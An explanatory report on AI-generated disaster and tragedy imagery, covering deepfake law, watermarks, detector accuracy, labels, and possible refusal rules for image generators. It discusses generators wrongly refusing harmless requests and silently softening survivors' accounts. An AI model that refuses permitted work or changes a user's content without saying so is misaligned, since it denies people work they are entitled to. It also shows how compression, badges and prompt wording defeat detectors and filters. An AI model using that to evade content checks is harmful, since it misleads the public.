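The picture counts as a deepfake in France because the street and the flood are real, even though the woman is invented. A newspaper that generated and published it without a label would have broken Article 50. The private resident faces more legal risk under the French penal code, which punishes false information that makes people believe in a disaster and is likely to send rescuers out needlessly. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. Since the flood is real, a prosecutor would have to argue that the stranded woman alone counted as a false emergency.

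The resident would face the most legal trouble in China. The Pengshui notice condemned people for exaggerating a disaster as well as for inventing one, and adding a fictional victim exaggerates it. Failing to declare the use of AI would separately breach the labelling measures. A label would avoid that breach, but the Chongqing case suggests it would not prevent detention.

India's ban on deceptive scenes does not clearly cover the picture, because the flood did occur and the woman is not real, so the picture does not misrepresent anyone's conduct. A regulator could still argue that her stranding is an event that never happened. The resident might also have broken the Disaster Management Act of 2005, under which a false alarm about a disaster or its severity can bring up to a year in prison, but only if it leads to panic.

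In Texas, the resident would probably face no charge unless they knew the post was false and it was the kind of report that would send out a boat crew. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects the platform from liability for users' posts. It is unsettled whether Section 230 also protects the company whose generator made the picture, because the company helped create it.

Because the woman is invented, no one has a claim over her likeness in any of the four places. If she had the face of a real resident who drowned, that resident's children could sue in China, but in Texas they would have to show that her face was used commercially. If the resident who made the post added a donation link for the stranded woman and kept the money, that would be fraud in all four places, with or without an AI label.

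## Do labels, watermarks and detectors work while news is breaking?

The labelling laws in the EU, China and India all depend on somebody being able to recognise a synthetic picture after others have copied, cropped and compressed it. A watermark or signed record can identify the generator if it survives those changes. Otherwise, people have to judge the picture by its looks or use a detector. The result helps the public only if it reaches them as a label they notice and understand.

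### What a watermark proves

Lead Stories ran the Facebook version of the before-and-after pair from the Nepal floods through Verify, the checking tool that OpenAI had announced in May 2026, according to TechStory. The tool found a SynthID watermark in both halves. An Instagram post presented the pair as Trishuli Bazaar, a Nepalese town that the flood had hit.

Provenance checks rarely go better than this. The watermark had survived Facebook's processing, reading the result took no forensic skill, and the check didn't depend on the generator having made a visible mistake.

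The watermark could not settle the claim about Trishuli Bazaar, though. Lead Stories checked that by comparing the pictures with views of the real town, which is densely built on a floodplain inside a bend of the river and looks nothing like the town pictured. Reuters had published genuine photographs of the damage there on 26 August, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the watermark that Trishuli Bazaar had escaped the flood.

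OpenAI's warning that a positive result may mean only that an image was edited also applies to Google's tool. In March 2026, Lead Stories gave Google's Gemini a picture that supposedly showed rescuers pulling the body of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, from rubble. Gemini reported a SynthID watermark but did not indicate whether the image was fully generated or partly edited. A six-fingered hand in the picture made full generation more likely. An expert can sometimes learn more from the watermark itself. Full Fact showed Hany Farid the pictures of the 2025 Afghan earthquake that British newspapers had published. He examined the SynthID signal in detail and judged that they were most likely fully generated.

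Without an expert, the ambiguity is easy to exploit. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a bombed street could use an AI generator to brighten it, post the watermarked copy, and invite people to check it for a watermark.

### When the check finds nothing

OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, but OpenAI's tool detects only the marks in OpenAI's output, and Gemini detects only those in Google's. A fact-checker who had tried only Gemini on the Nepal pair would presumably have found nothing. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real.

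A screenshot doesn't preserve Content Credentials, and an ordinary upload can also remove them. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) audited four platforms by posting AI-generated files and downloading them again. Most of the original provenance signals were gone, but those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can read remained.

The same audit measured how often platforms act on the signals. Of 17 generated files, 15 carried a signal that the researchers could detect. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%:

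| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

The numbers are small, so the ranking could change with another batch of files. The test was also easy, because nearly all the files carried a signal that software could read to identify them as AI-generated. Pictures from an open-weight model may carry no such signal. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a harder measure from the audit, in which platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified on subjects considered a risk to society under EU law.

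TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the data of files people downloaded. That could help in cases like the San Francisco flood video, which someone moved from TikTok to X. X might have been able to read the label if that person had downloaded the file, but a screen recording would not have kept it.

Provenance data can also identify real footage. YouTube labels a video "Captured with a camera" when its Content Credentials support that. In an emergency, this may be more useful than marking fakes, because a witness has good reason to keep the record intact and a hoaxer can't easily produce one. But it requires a camera that signs its files and a platform that doesn't strip the signature, and many genuine witnesses will have neither. The label would also appear on a signed video of last year's earthquake, even if someone posted it as footage of a new one.

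### Can people tell by looking?

The most relevant test of detection is RA-Bench, Liang and colleagues' collection of real and generated crisis clips. A group of twenty students reviewed nearly all the clips, with three students judging each one. They marked each clip real, generated or uncertain without knowing where it came from.

They recognised 68.6% of the clips from four generators that anyone can download as generated, but only 52.9% of those from five closed commercial ones. They also mistook real footage for generated footage in 22.8% of their judgements.

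Individual students recognised between 18.8% and 87.5% of the generated clips, and one student accepted only 13.7% of the real clips as real. A high score at spotting fakes may therefore mean only that a person distrusts clips in general, so there is good reason to be sceptical of online quizzes that contain only fakes.

These students had training, could replay each clip, and knew that some clips were synthetic. People scrolling through a feed on the night of a flood have none of these advantages. They do have captions and replies, which the study left out and which can help or mislead them.

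### Can software?

A detector's catch rate is the share of synthetic clips it flags, and its pass rate is the share of real clips it doesn't flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A coin toss scores 50%, and so does a program that labels every clip real.

| Detector | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 99.2% | 51.8% |
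| BusterX++ | 6.3% | 93.7% | 50.0% |
| Skyra, given the time of each frame | 49.6% | 87.4% | 68.5% |
| Skyra, given only frame numbers | 53.6% | 55.4% | 54.4% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models, and the figures are for a plain request to call each clip real or fake. The models were given 16 frames from each clip and no watermark data. That test differs from the SynthID check that Gemini ran on the Khamenei picture, which looked for a hidden signal. People who ask a chatbot "is this AI?" may not know which kind of check produced the answer.

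Skyra and BusterX++ are models that researchers had trained further to spot AI video. BusterX++ called almost everything real. The version of Skyra in the table did best, but it normally receives the time of each frame along with the pictures. When Liang and colleagues replaced those times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, most of its advantage disappeared. Skyra had apparently learned to treat five seconds as a sign of AI. In one set of examples released with it, 53.2% of the generated clips ended at exactly five seconds, compared with 4.0% of the real ones.

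Seven older detectors did no better. Liang and colleagues measured these by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a synthetic clip a higher suspicion score than a real one, so 50% is again no better than random guessing. These detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. Anyone considering a detector because of a 98% score should therefore check which generators it was tested on.

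Every clip in RA-Bench starts from a real frame, which is a realistic way to fake news but makes the clips harder for some detectors to catch. With one open-weight generator, the trained models caught 70.5% of clips made from text alone, 42.7% of those that started from a real frame, and 28.3% of those that started and ended on real frames. Animating a genuine news photograph can therefore make a fake harder to detect, even if the hoaxer isn't trying to evade detectors.

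Software could still be valuable if it caught the fakes that people miss. Liang and colleagues tested this with the 633 generated clips that had fooled all five reviewers. Gemini was least useful on these clips. It caught 34.3% of them, and its balanced accuracy was 54.7%.

### What sharing does to a clip

A fake flood video has usually been altered by the time it reaches a moderator. To imitate this, Liang and colleagues took clips of 150 events, compressed each clip twice, halved its width and height, reduced it to eight frames a second and added an invented news badge in the corner. Across five set-ups of the detectors Skyra and BusterX++, the average detection rate fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

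Compression alone brought it down to 29.9%. Adding the badge to the compressed clips brought it down to 14.0%, although the badge covered only a small corner and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The detectors also became more likely to classify real clips as real when they had the badge. They seem to treat a broadcaster's logo as evidence that a clip is real, as many viewers do.

This was a simulation, and a clip shared only once may be in much better condition. The simulation did not include Gemini. Liang and colleagues also did not test Hive, a commercial detector that fact-checkers often use. Newer detectors may do better, but newer generators may also be harder to detect.

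Fact-checkers rarely rely on a detector alone. When Lead Stories examined a video of the Nepal flood tearing through a village, Hive's detector rated it 97.2% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories also pointed to red boxes that appeared from nowhere and motorcycles that were far too large. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* describes what appears to be the same clip, in which people seem to walk towards the wave. It also reports a SynthID watermark, which together with the visual errors left little need for the detector's score.

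### A thousand clips after an earthquake

Hive's 97.2% is the chance that the clip was fake only if about 97% of clips with such a score are synthetic. That depends partly on how common synthetic clips are to begin with.

Suppose people post 1,000 clips in the hours after an earthquake, and 50 are synthetic. The 50 is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable count for any real disaster. If a platform runs all the clips through a detector that performs as Gemini did on RA-Bench, it catches 54.4% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 27.6% of the real ones.

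| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Real clips | 262 | 688 | 950 |
| All clips | 289 | 711 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 289 flagged clips are synthetic. A flag therefore raises the chance that a clip is synthetic from 5% to only about 9%, and a pass lowers it only to 3%. If the platform put an AI label on every flagged clip, it would tell viewers that 262 genuine recordings of the earthquake were probably fake, and some of those might show where people were trapped.

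The students would do slightly better, catching about 30 of the synthetic clips and doubting 217 of the real ones.

False alarms cause most of the trouble. With the same catch rate, the platform would have to wrongly flag fewer than 3% of real clips for most of its flags to be right. The older detectors can't do this. When Liang and colleagues set them to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught at most 7.5% of the synthetic ones on average, which here would mean about 4 correct flags and 48 false ones.

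The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker whose readers send in only clips that already look suspicious. If half of those clips are synthetic, about two-thirds of the detector's flags will be correct. That is too few to conclude that a flagged clip is synthetic, but the flags are a reasonable way to decide which clip to examine first. A platform could similarly use the detector to choose which popular clips a person should review before the platform recommends them further.

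### Do people notice labels and believe them?

AI labels only help people who see them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that most synthetic images in TikTok and Instagram search results had no proper label. Instagram often hid its labels by default, and its web version did not show them at all. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports discussions with 18 people in Europe and the US, many of whom had never noticed AI labels, even on platforms that used them. Platforms may have improved since, but experiments that place a clear label on every synthetic image still test labels under the best conditions.

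Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran the largest such experiments on images, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). In late 2023, they showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images that had really circulated. Only some people saw a label. After an unrelated task, everyone rated how much they believed the post's claim.

Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, but many people who saw a label still believed the content. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a label was more sceptical than roughly 58% to 60% of those who didn't.

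A label saying only that AI had generated the picture lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, while a label that also warned that the picture could mislead people lowered it by 0.34 in the second. The plain AI label also had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. These results support the Oversight Board's request that Meta use its High Risk labels more often, since the ordinary "AI content" label is closer to the weaker wording.

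The two Nepal images show how limited a plain label can be. Nicholas found that Meta had labeled one Facebook post of them "AI content", but dozens of other accounts had republished the images. Some may have copied them before the label appeared, or from somewhere else.

Timing is a serious gap in this research. Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants the label and the picture together. In a real emergency, a label may appear after most people have scrolled past the picture, and they will probably never see the label.

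### What happens to the posts without a label?

Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments used only false posts and synthetic images, so they could not show how labels affect everything else in a feed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* includes an experiment that could. Its 1,354 participants, from the EU and the US, judged true and false claims, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

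The labels helped people slightly in rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real, unlabelled photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

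Participants seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and no label as "true". This mistake is understandable, but it is a serious one during disasters, when old footage with a new caption may well be more common than synthetic pictures. A label on the generated Nepal pair could make the Japanese landslide video, which a Facebook user passed off as footage of the same flood, look a little more trustworthy.

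Unlabelled synthetic pictures also benefited. People who saw labelling with mistakes were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw correct labelling, presumably because some of the fakes had no label. Real platforms miss many fakes, so their users are in a similar position to the people who saw labelling with mistakes.

Psychologists call this an implied truth effect, first found in research on fact-checkers' warnings. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persisted even after researchers told participants how they had chosen which posts to label, so a help page explaining what labels mean will probably not be enough. However, an earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such effect, and images may work differently from text.

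Three-quarters of participants still wanted the labels on real platforms. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% thought they had noticed AI images without a label, though there weren't any. The question may have prompted that answer, but the result suggests that even a perfect labelling system would face a good deal of suspicion.

A more detailed label might discourage the shortcut. LeeYouk built a system in which the person posting marks the part of an image that AI changed and explains why, and viewers can blur that part. Fifteen viewers tried it on images of the conflict between the US and Iran. They used the explanations to judge the posts, but approving of an explanation did not reliably make them trust what the image showed. This is sensible, because the explanation describes how the image was changed, not whether the event happened as shown. Study participants also have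 much more patience for reading explanations than someone looking for news of a relative.

### Feelings that outlast the label

People can accept that a video is fake and still let it affect them. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. Many of those who had been told it was fake still relied on it when judging whether the person was guilty.

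This matters when someone uses a fake to accuse a victim. If the picture of Arsen Ostrovsky having blood applied to his face carried a label, viewers would learn that no camera had recorded the scene, but some might still suspect him.

The damage a deepfake does to a person's reputation may fade. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment with deepfake videos of politicians in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. General warnings about media literacy did almost nothing. By the end of the week, the bad feelings had largely gone, with or without the fact-checks. However, the participants saw the fakes in an isolated experiment, and the victim of an attack may face new ones every day.

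Another study reported by PsyPost found a similar result for written political messages. Although 92% of participants believed a label saying who or what had written the message, the label did not change how persuasive the message was. This isn't necessarily irrational, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a picture offered as proof that something happened.

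None of these experiments involved a disaster, and none measured grief. They tested whether strangers changed their minds about a claim or a person.

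## How should a generator answer a request to picture a real tragedy?

Labels and detectors only help once a synthetic picture exists, and they miss many of them. A generator could prevent more harm by refusing to make the picture, but a refusal also stops people with good reasons for asking. Refugees have used generators to show what happened to them in camps that kept cameras out, and climate researchers have used them to show people their own street under water.

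### Pictures of what refugees remember

From 2012, Australia sent hundreds of asylum seekers to detention centres on Nauru and Manus Island in Papua New Guinea, where journalists had little access and early rules banned mobile phones. The law firm Maurice Blackburn collected statements from detainees for a class action. It dropped the class action after Australia's High Court ruled in a separate case in 2021 that indefinite immigration detention was lawful. The firm then published 32 statements as *Exhibit A-i*, a book and website with more than 130 AI-generated images, to keep the testimony from sitting in an archive.

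In *These images aren't real*, Whiteman writes that the team fed the statements into Midjourney, and a designer then spent up to a week with each refugee correcting the results. Saman, an Iranian who uses an alias, had described waking at night to patch holes in his mosquito net. He said the pictures came "very, very, very close to reality". According to Maurice Blackburn, the refugees also led a reference group that oversaw the project.

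This is a much better process than Amnesty's in Colombia, because the people who had been there could reject inaccurate pictures. But the pictures still look like photographs. ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* describes one of a burning body face down on gravel, which illustrates a witness's account of seeing another refugee kill himself. The witness could consent to a picture of their own memory, but not on behalf of the man who died.

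Kim Wade, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, told Whiteman that realistic pictures make a written claim more believable. Her colleagues found that doctored photographs of public events changed how people remembered them, even when the pictures carried a warning that they had been edited. Realistic pictures help the refugees if their statements are accurate, but they would help a false statement just as much.

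The project also divided the judges of the D&AD design and advertising awards. Havlin (2023) reports in *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography* that they refused to consider it as documentary photography because an award would undermine documentary photographers. They moved it to conceptual photography and shortlisted it. Jess Crombie, who lectures on ethics at the London College of Communication, argued that the result might be more authentic than an outsider's photographs because people who had lived through detention made the editorial decisions. She was less happy with a plan to put the images in stock libraries beside real photojournalism, which she said would get "a bit murky".

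The stock library plan is the hardest part to defend. In the book, each picture accompanies the testimony behind it, but a stock library would sell the pictures to people who may never read that testimony. Jennifer Kanis, the firm's principal lawyer, said the firm used AI instead of commissioned artists to give the refugees more control. That is a good reason to use a generator, but it doesn't justify making the pictures photorealistic, because Midjourney can also make drawings, which the refugees could have corrected in the same way.

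Realistic AI images can also hurt other witnesses. WITNESS, which runs a team that examines suspected deepfakes, reports in its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025) that in recent cases people had publicly dismissed about a third of the genuine videos as AI. People send the team videos that are already in dispute, so the share for all genuine videos is surely much lower. Still, this supports WITNESS's guidance on using AI for advocacy, in which anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) accept artistic pictures of testimony but say that nobody should generate people and events when real footage exists and is obtainable. Some footage of Manus exists, including a 2017 film that the detainee Behrouz Boochani shot on a hidden phone. There is much less footage of the alleged violence, so the case for illustrating it is stronger.

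### Hiding a witness's face

A generator can also replace the face of a real witness who wants to stay anonymous. The BBC did this for interviewees in a 2022 documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, as it explains in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024). They all consented before filming, the narrator explained the technique, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. The BBC wanted to keep the emotion in people's faces and thought blurring can make an innocent person look like a criminal.

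The Canadian broadcaster CBC considered but rejected the same technique for a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to a romance fraud. Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024) explains that the invented face might have resembled a real stranger, and that CBC could not be sure the software company would protect the original footage. Viewers would also have judged the man's character from a face that wasn't his. CBC now forbids AI faces and voices for confidential sources and instead uses blurring, silhouettes and altered voices, which audiences already understand.

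Neither broadcaster had tested how viewers would react. Netflix learned how they react when it released a film in February 2026 about Lucy Letby, a British nurse convicted of murdering seven babies. The mother of one victim appeared with an AI-generated face and the label "digitally anonymized", according to PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026). In IBTimes UK's *Netflix's Lucy Letby Doc Sparks Outrage Over AI Usage*, critics cited the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a face that is almost human. Viewers knew from the label that the face was artificial, but it still distracted them from what the mother was saying.

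### Reconstruction, history and satire

The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, began work on AI after its co-director Stephanie Jenkins found that producers were making false historical footage with little or no disclosure, according to Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*. Its directors explain their guidelines in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*. They accept that generated pictures can help tell the stories of people missing from the historical record, or show a place that few people photographed. But they warn that other films may reuse an invented picture as real, "forever muddying the historical record".

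The guidelines therefore ask film-makers to consider the value of primary sources and to tell audiences about generated material. During editing, a temporary watermark keeps colleagues from mistaking it for archive footage. The production team also keeps a cue sheet with the prompt, the software version, the date and where the material appears in the film. Most users of consumer generators will never write a cue sheet, but the generator could save the same information in the file.

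The Producers Guild of America's *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (2025) describes a careful use of AI in a documentary by Haley Watson. Her subject, Jaime, had transitioned since writing the diary entries Watson wanted to use, and hormones had changed Jaime's voice. Watson considered using AI to recreate the earlier voice, and involved Jaime throughout. Unlike Joaquin Oliver, who was depicted by an avatar, Jaime had written the words and could object to the result.

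Havlin describes a historical example, *90 Miles*, in which the photographer Michael Christopher Brown used AI to illustrate events that led Cubans to leave for Florida. Brown had been unable to photograph many of these subjects, but he wrote that there must be barriers around some AI images. A teacher could use such pictures to start a discussion, though they would be a poor source of facts about clothes or buildings. The Archival Producers Alliance says most physical archives are not yet digitised, so generators learn from an incomplete record. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake is an easier subject for a lesson, because pupils can compare a generated watercolour with real photographs and look for mistakes.

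Pictures of past tragedies can still affect living people. Argentina's military dictatorship took about 500 children from parents it had killed or made disappear, and many went to families close to the armed forces. The artist Santiago Barros combined photographs of the parents in Midjourney to show what the children might look like as adults, hoping to reach people unsure of their origins. The grandmothers' organisation that searches for the children praised the project but warned that only DNA can identify anyone. In Partnership on AI's *How much transparency does an artist need to provide*, WITNESS criticises Barros for not asking the relatives first and for disclosing the use of AI only in hashtags. Someone who looked nothing like the portrait might wrongly conclude that they were not the missing child.

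There is a strong case for allowing satire freely, because its targets are often powerful people who would never consent to it. anlen and Vazquez Llorente agree that political satire may not need the subject's consent, but also ask whether it shows anybody else and how easily someone could remove its watermark. The watermark matters because satire can lose its context, as the spoof pictures of Disney World did. A cartoon about a failed rescue can mock the minister responsible without using the face of anyone who drowned.

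### Floods that have not happened yet

In 2021 Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, launched a website called *This Climate Does Not Exist*. Visitors enter an address and choose a flood, a wildfire or smog. For a flood, one neural network marks where water should go in the Google Street View photo of the address, and another paints the water, including reflections. In a piece also titled *This Climate Does Not Exist*, Tousignant explains that the researchers wanted to make climate change feel less distant. People who tried an early version described feeling sad, empathetic or motivated to act.

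These comments don't show that anyone changed their behaviour. Tortum (2022), in *What Climate Will Exist?*, notes that such change is hard to measure and interviews Toby Smith, who runs a project on climate photography. Smith said people need to believe that a picture shows something that happened to real people. In his view, a picture of an invented flood may move them less than a photograph of a real one, and distrust of the picture could increase scepticism about climate change.

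The website also simulates water about a metre deep without predicting the risk at that address, so a resident on a hill could get much the same alarming picture as one beside a river. *360CityGML* (2025) describes a more informative system, which produces equally realistic pictures by adding officially predicted water levels to real 360-degree street video. Residents can compare different floods and check the depth at each building.

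### Five possible rules

OpenAI imposed a **subject ban** in 2022, when its rules for DALL·E 2 excluded major geopolitical events, disease and violence. A stricter ban would refuse every picture about disasters, attacks, epidemics or violent deaths. Such a rule is simple to explain and doesn't require a judgement about the user.

A **delay** would block pictures of an event for, say, two weeks after it happened. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's general terms include one, but newsrooms do something similar when they hold a picture until they have checked it. WITNESS's submission on the 2025 Israel-Iran war provides the best argument for a delay, though WITNESS itself recommends better provenance, detection and labels. Synthetic scenes of the war spread before anyone could verify them, while both governments told people not to share footage and blackouts cut off communication.

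Under a **victim rule**, a generator would refuse to depict identifiable victims, at least without consent. OpenAI's consent rules for Sora came close to this. Sora's "characters" feature also let people withdraw permission to use their likeness, according to Digital Watch's *Sora strengthens AI video safety through consent and traceability controls*. For the dead, anlen and Vazquez Llorente recommend strict consent from next of kin, the community or others, depending on the culture and the risks.

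A **style rule** would allow drawings, diagrams and paintings of real tragedies but not pictures that look like photographs. AP applies this principle to its graphics. Under CBC's standards, a simulated scene must similarly make clear that it is an evocation, and CBC should warn viewers if they might still be confused.

A **purpose test** would consider what the picture is for. This is closest to the approach of Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, media organisations and campaigners. Its *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* includes depicting events that did not occur among the techniques that people can use either responsibly or harmfully. It lists entertainment, art, satire, education and research as possible responsible uses. The coalition also asks toolmakers to publish their restrictions and try to enforce them. Google's rules against misleading people "in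 order to deceive" similarly depend on purpose.

### Six requests

The table applies each rule to the same requests. It assumes that the survivor's account and the child's death are more than two weeks old, and that the users want realistic pictures of the survivor's account and the future flood.

| Request | Subject ban | Two-week delay | Victim rule | Style rule | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
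| Phone-style photo of tonight's flood in a named town | Refuse | Refuse, if the generator has news of the flood | Allow | Refuse | Probably refuse, unless the user gives a good reason |
| Watercolour of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Survivor's account with the face hidden | Refuse | Allow | Allow, if no other detail identifies a victim | Refuse | Allow |
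| Named dead child speaking | Refuse | Allow | Refuse without consent | Allow as a cartoon | Allow for a parents' campaign, refuse for clickbait |
| One's own street under a future flood | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Political cartoon about a failed rescue | Refuse | Refuse for two weeks | Allow, if no victim is recognisable | Allow | Allow |

The subject ban stops the flood hoax, but also the history lesson and the cartoon. A delay is less restrictive, but it blocks the cartoon during the weeks when people are arguing about the rescue. It also does nothing for a mother like Denise Fergus, who was still grieving thirty years after her son's murder.

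The victim rule would protect Fergus but not the people of Tewkesbury, because a false picture of Church Street can be dangerous even if it shows nobody. The style rule prevents the fake phone photo, but it doesn't protect victims because it permits a cartoon toddler who describes his own murder.

In principle, the purpose test gives the most sensible answers. In November 2021 an Israeli campaign against domestic violence released a video in which murdered women appeared to speak. The Algemeiner's *'I Was Murdered'* quotes the likeness of Michal Sela naming her husband as her killer and asking viewers to listen. Partnership on AI lists a case study on how the AI video company D-ID obtained consent to recreate victims of domestic violence. A purpose test can distinguish such a campaign from a clip made for advertising money, even if both show a dead person speaking. But it works only if someone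 can check the purpose and the consent, as a company can when it meets the family. A consumer generator can't check either from a typed request.

The best default for a consumer generator is probably to combine the style rule with the victim rule. The generator would make the watercolour and the cartoon, produce drawings rather than photorealistic images of the flood, the survivor's account and the future street, and refuse to make the dead child speak. This would rule out the photorealism of *Exhibit A-i* and *This Climate Does Not Exist*, which is a real loss. Specialist services could still offer realistic pictures to people who can show the testimony, the flood data or the family's consent.

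### What a generator cannot know

If someone asks for a picture of a flood that began after the model's training ended, a generator without search cannot distinguish the real emergency from the plot of a novel. Search helps once there are reports, but a blackout like Iran's can delay them for days. The model maker could instead send the generator a list of current disasters, though it would omit small local floods. The style rule avoids much of this problem, because a request for a phone-style photo of a disaster in a real town is risky whether or not the disaster has begun.

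The generator also can't verify the user's stated purpose. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that assesses intention, but such a system can rely only on the user's words.

Offering a drawing instead of a realistic image reduces the risk of deception without requiring a judgement about who is honest. A teacher can explain a flood almost as well with an obviously painted picture, but that picture would be almost useless to a hoaxer. A drawing works for many honest purposes, though some people, such as a film-maker who needs a realistic shot, can't use one.

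Even an honest user cannot control how others later caption a picture. WITNESS notes that activists use AI pictures as symbols of solidarity or imagined futures, and that others can quickly present the same pictures as evidence.

Someone can get around even a strict style rule by asking for "brown water in an English high street" without naming a town, then adding the name in the caption. Refusing every realistic flood would prevent this, but it would also stop novelists, advertisers and film-makers from depicting plainly fictional floods. Accepting that some hoaxes will get through is more reasonable. Residents can at least recognise a generic street as the wrong place more easily.

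### What wrong refusals cost

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, the largest available test of wrong refusals. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. The researchers tested image generators on a sample of these prompts and on harmful versions of them. The table shows the share of each set that the generators refused.

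| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would encounter, because Cheng and colleagues selected prompts likely to cause refusals. All the generators are now old, and none of the nine categories is about disasters. The comparison is still useful because it shows that generators better at avoiding harmful pictures generally refused more harmless requests too. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

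The two versions of DALL·E 3 differed greatly, although they used the same image model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public in ChatGPT. If so, the rate of wrong refusals depends heavily on filters that a company can change without retraining the model.

A generator that refuses more requests can still refuse the wrong ones. On illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but only 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair, it refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling but accepted a realistic scene of smugglers planning their routes. A similar filter could block the 1906 watercolour because its prompt contains the word "earthquake", yet allow a fake phone photo whose prompt mentions only rain and a street name.

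The harm from a wrong refusal depends on the user. A teacher can find a photograph of San Francisco in a few minutes. A survivor who has finally decided to describe an assault may feel that they are again not being listened to, and may not try again. Someone who can't draw loses a way to criticise the government that a cartoonist would still have. WITNESS (2023) argues that rules on satire and other grey areas should follow international standards of free expression, which is a good reason not to treat a cartoon as a hoax just because both mention a disaster.

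A wrongly approved picture can do serious harm, and its maker usually can't withdraw it. But honest users probably far outnumber hoaxers. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a realistic picture of a flood in a named town, and 20 of them intend to deceive. Refusing them all stops the 20 but also turns away the other 980. If the generator offers a drawing instead, the 20 get a picture that will fool hardly anyone, and many of the 980 get something they can use.

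### Between refusing and complying

A generator can change the request before making the picture, or edit the picture afterwards. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a model that checks a finished image against the content rules and makes the smallest change needed to make it comply. This could work well for a cartoon that is acceptable except for one recognisable victim, whose face the system could make generic.

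Rewriting the request is riskier. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation* instructs a language model to remove violence, gore and horror. Applying those instructions to the testimony from Manus Island could turn an account of abuse into a picture of a quiet camp. anlen and Vazquez Llorente say that AI should not edit survivors' words or change their tone on its own, and softening a picture without telling the user does much the same thing.

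Changing the style usually preserves more of the meaning. A charcoal drawing can show guards beating someone and leave blank whatever the witness doesn't remember. The generator should still tell the user about the change, so a survivor can reject a style that makes the event look charming or childish.

Leaving out identifying details protects victims better than it prevents hoaxes. Removing a house number or a tattoo from the survivor's picture may keep an attacker from finding her. But a realistic picture of Church Street without the shop names can be used as a false report from any similar town. The resident who wants to picture a future flood needs the street's details, so it makes more sense to keep them and show the water as flat blue shading.

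A visible mark is the smallest change, and the easiest to crop out if it sits in a corner. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which gave its subjects new faces for their safety, used a better design, a halo effect around each altered face, according to WITNESS's analysis of Barros's portraits. Cropping out the halo would mean cropping into the person. A generator could similarly draw a coloured outline around everything it invented, including the waterline on a future street, though someone could still use another AI tool to paint over the outline.

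If someone asks for a phone-style photo of tonight's flood on Church Street, the generator could decline to make a realistic image, offer a drawing with "illustration" written across the water, and link to the official flood warnings. That would give a worried resident more useful information than the picture they asked for, and people on the street can take real photos.
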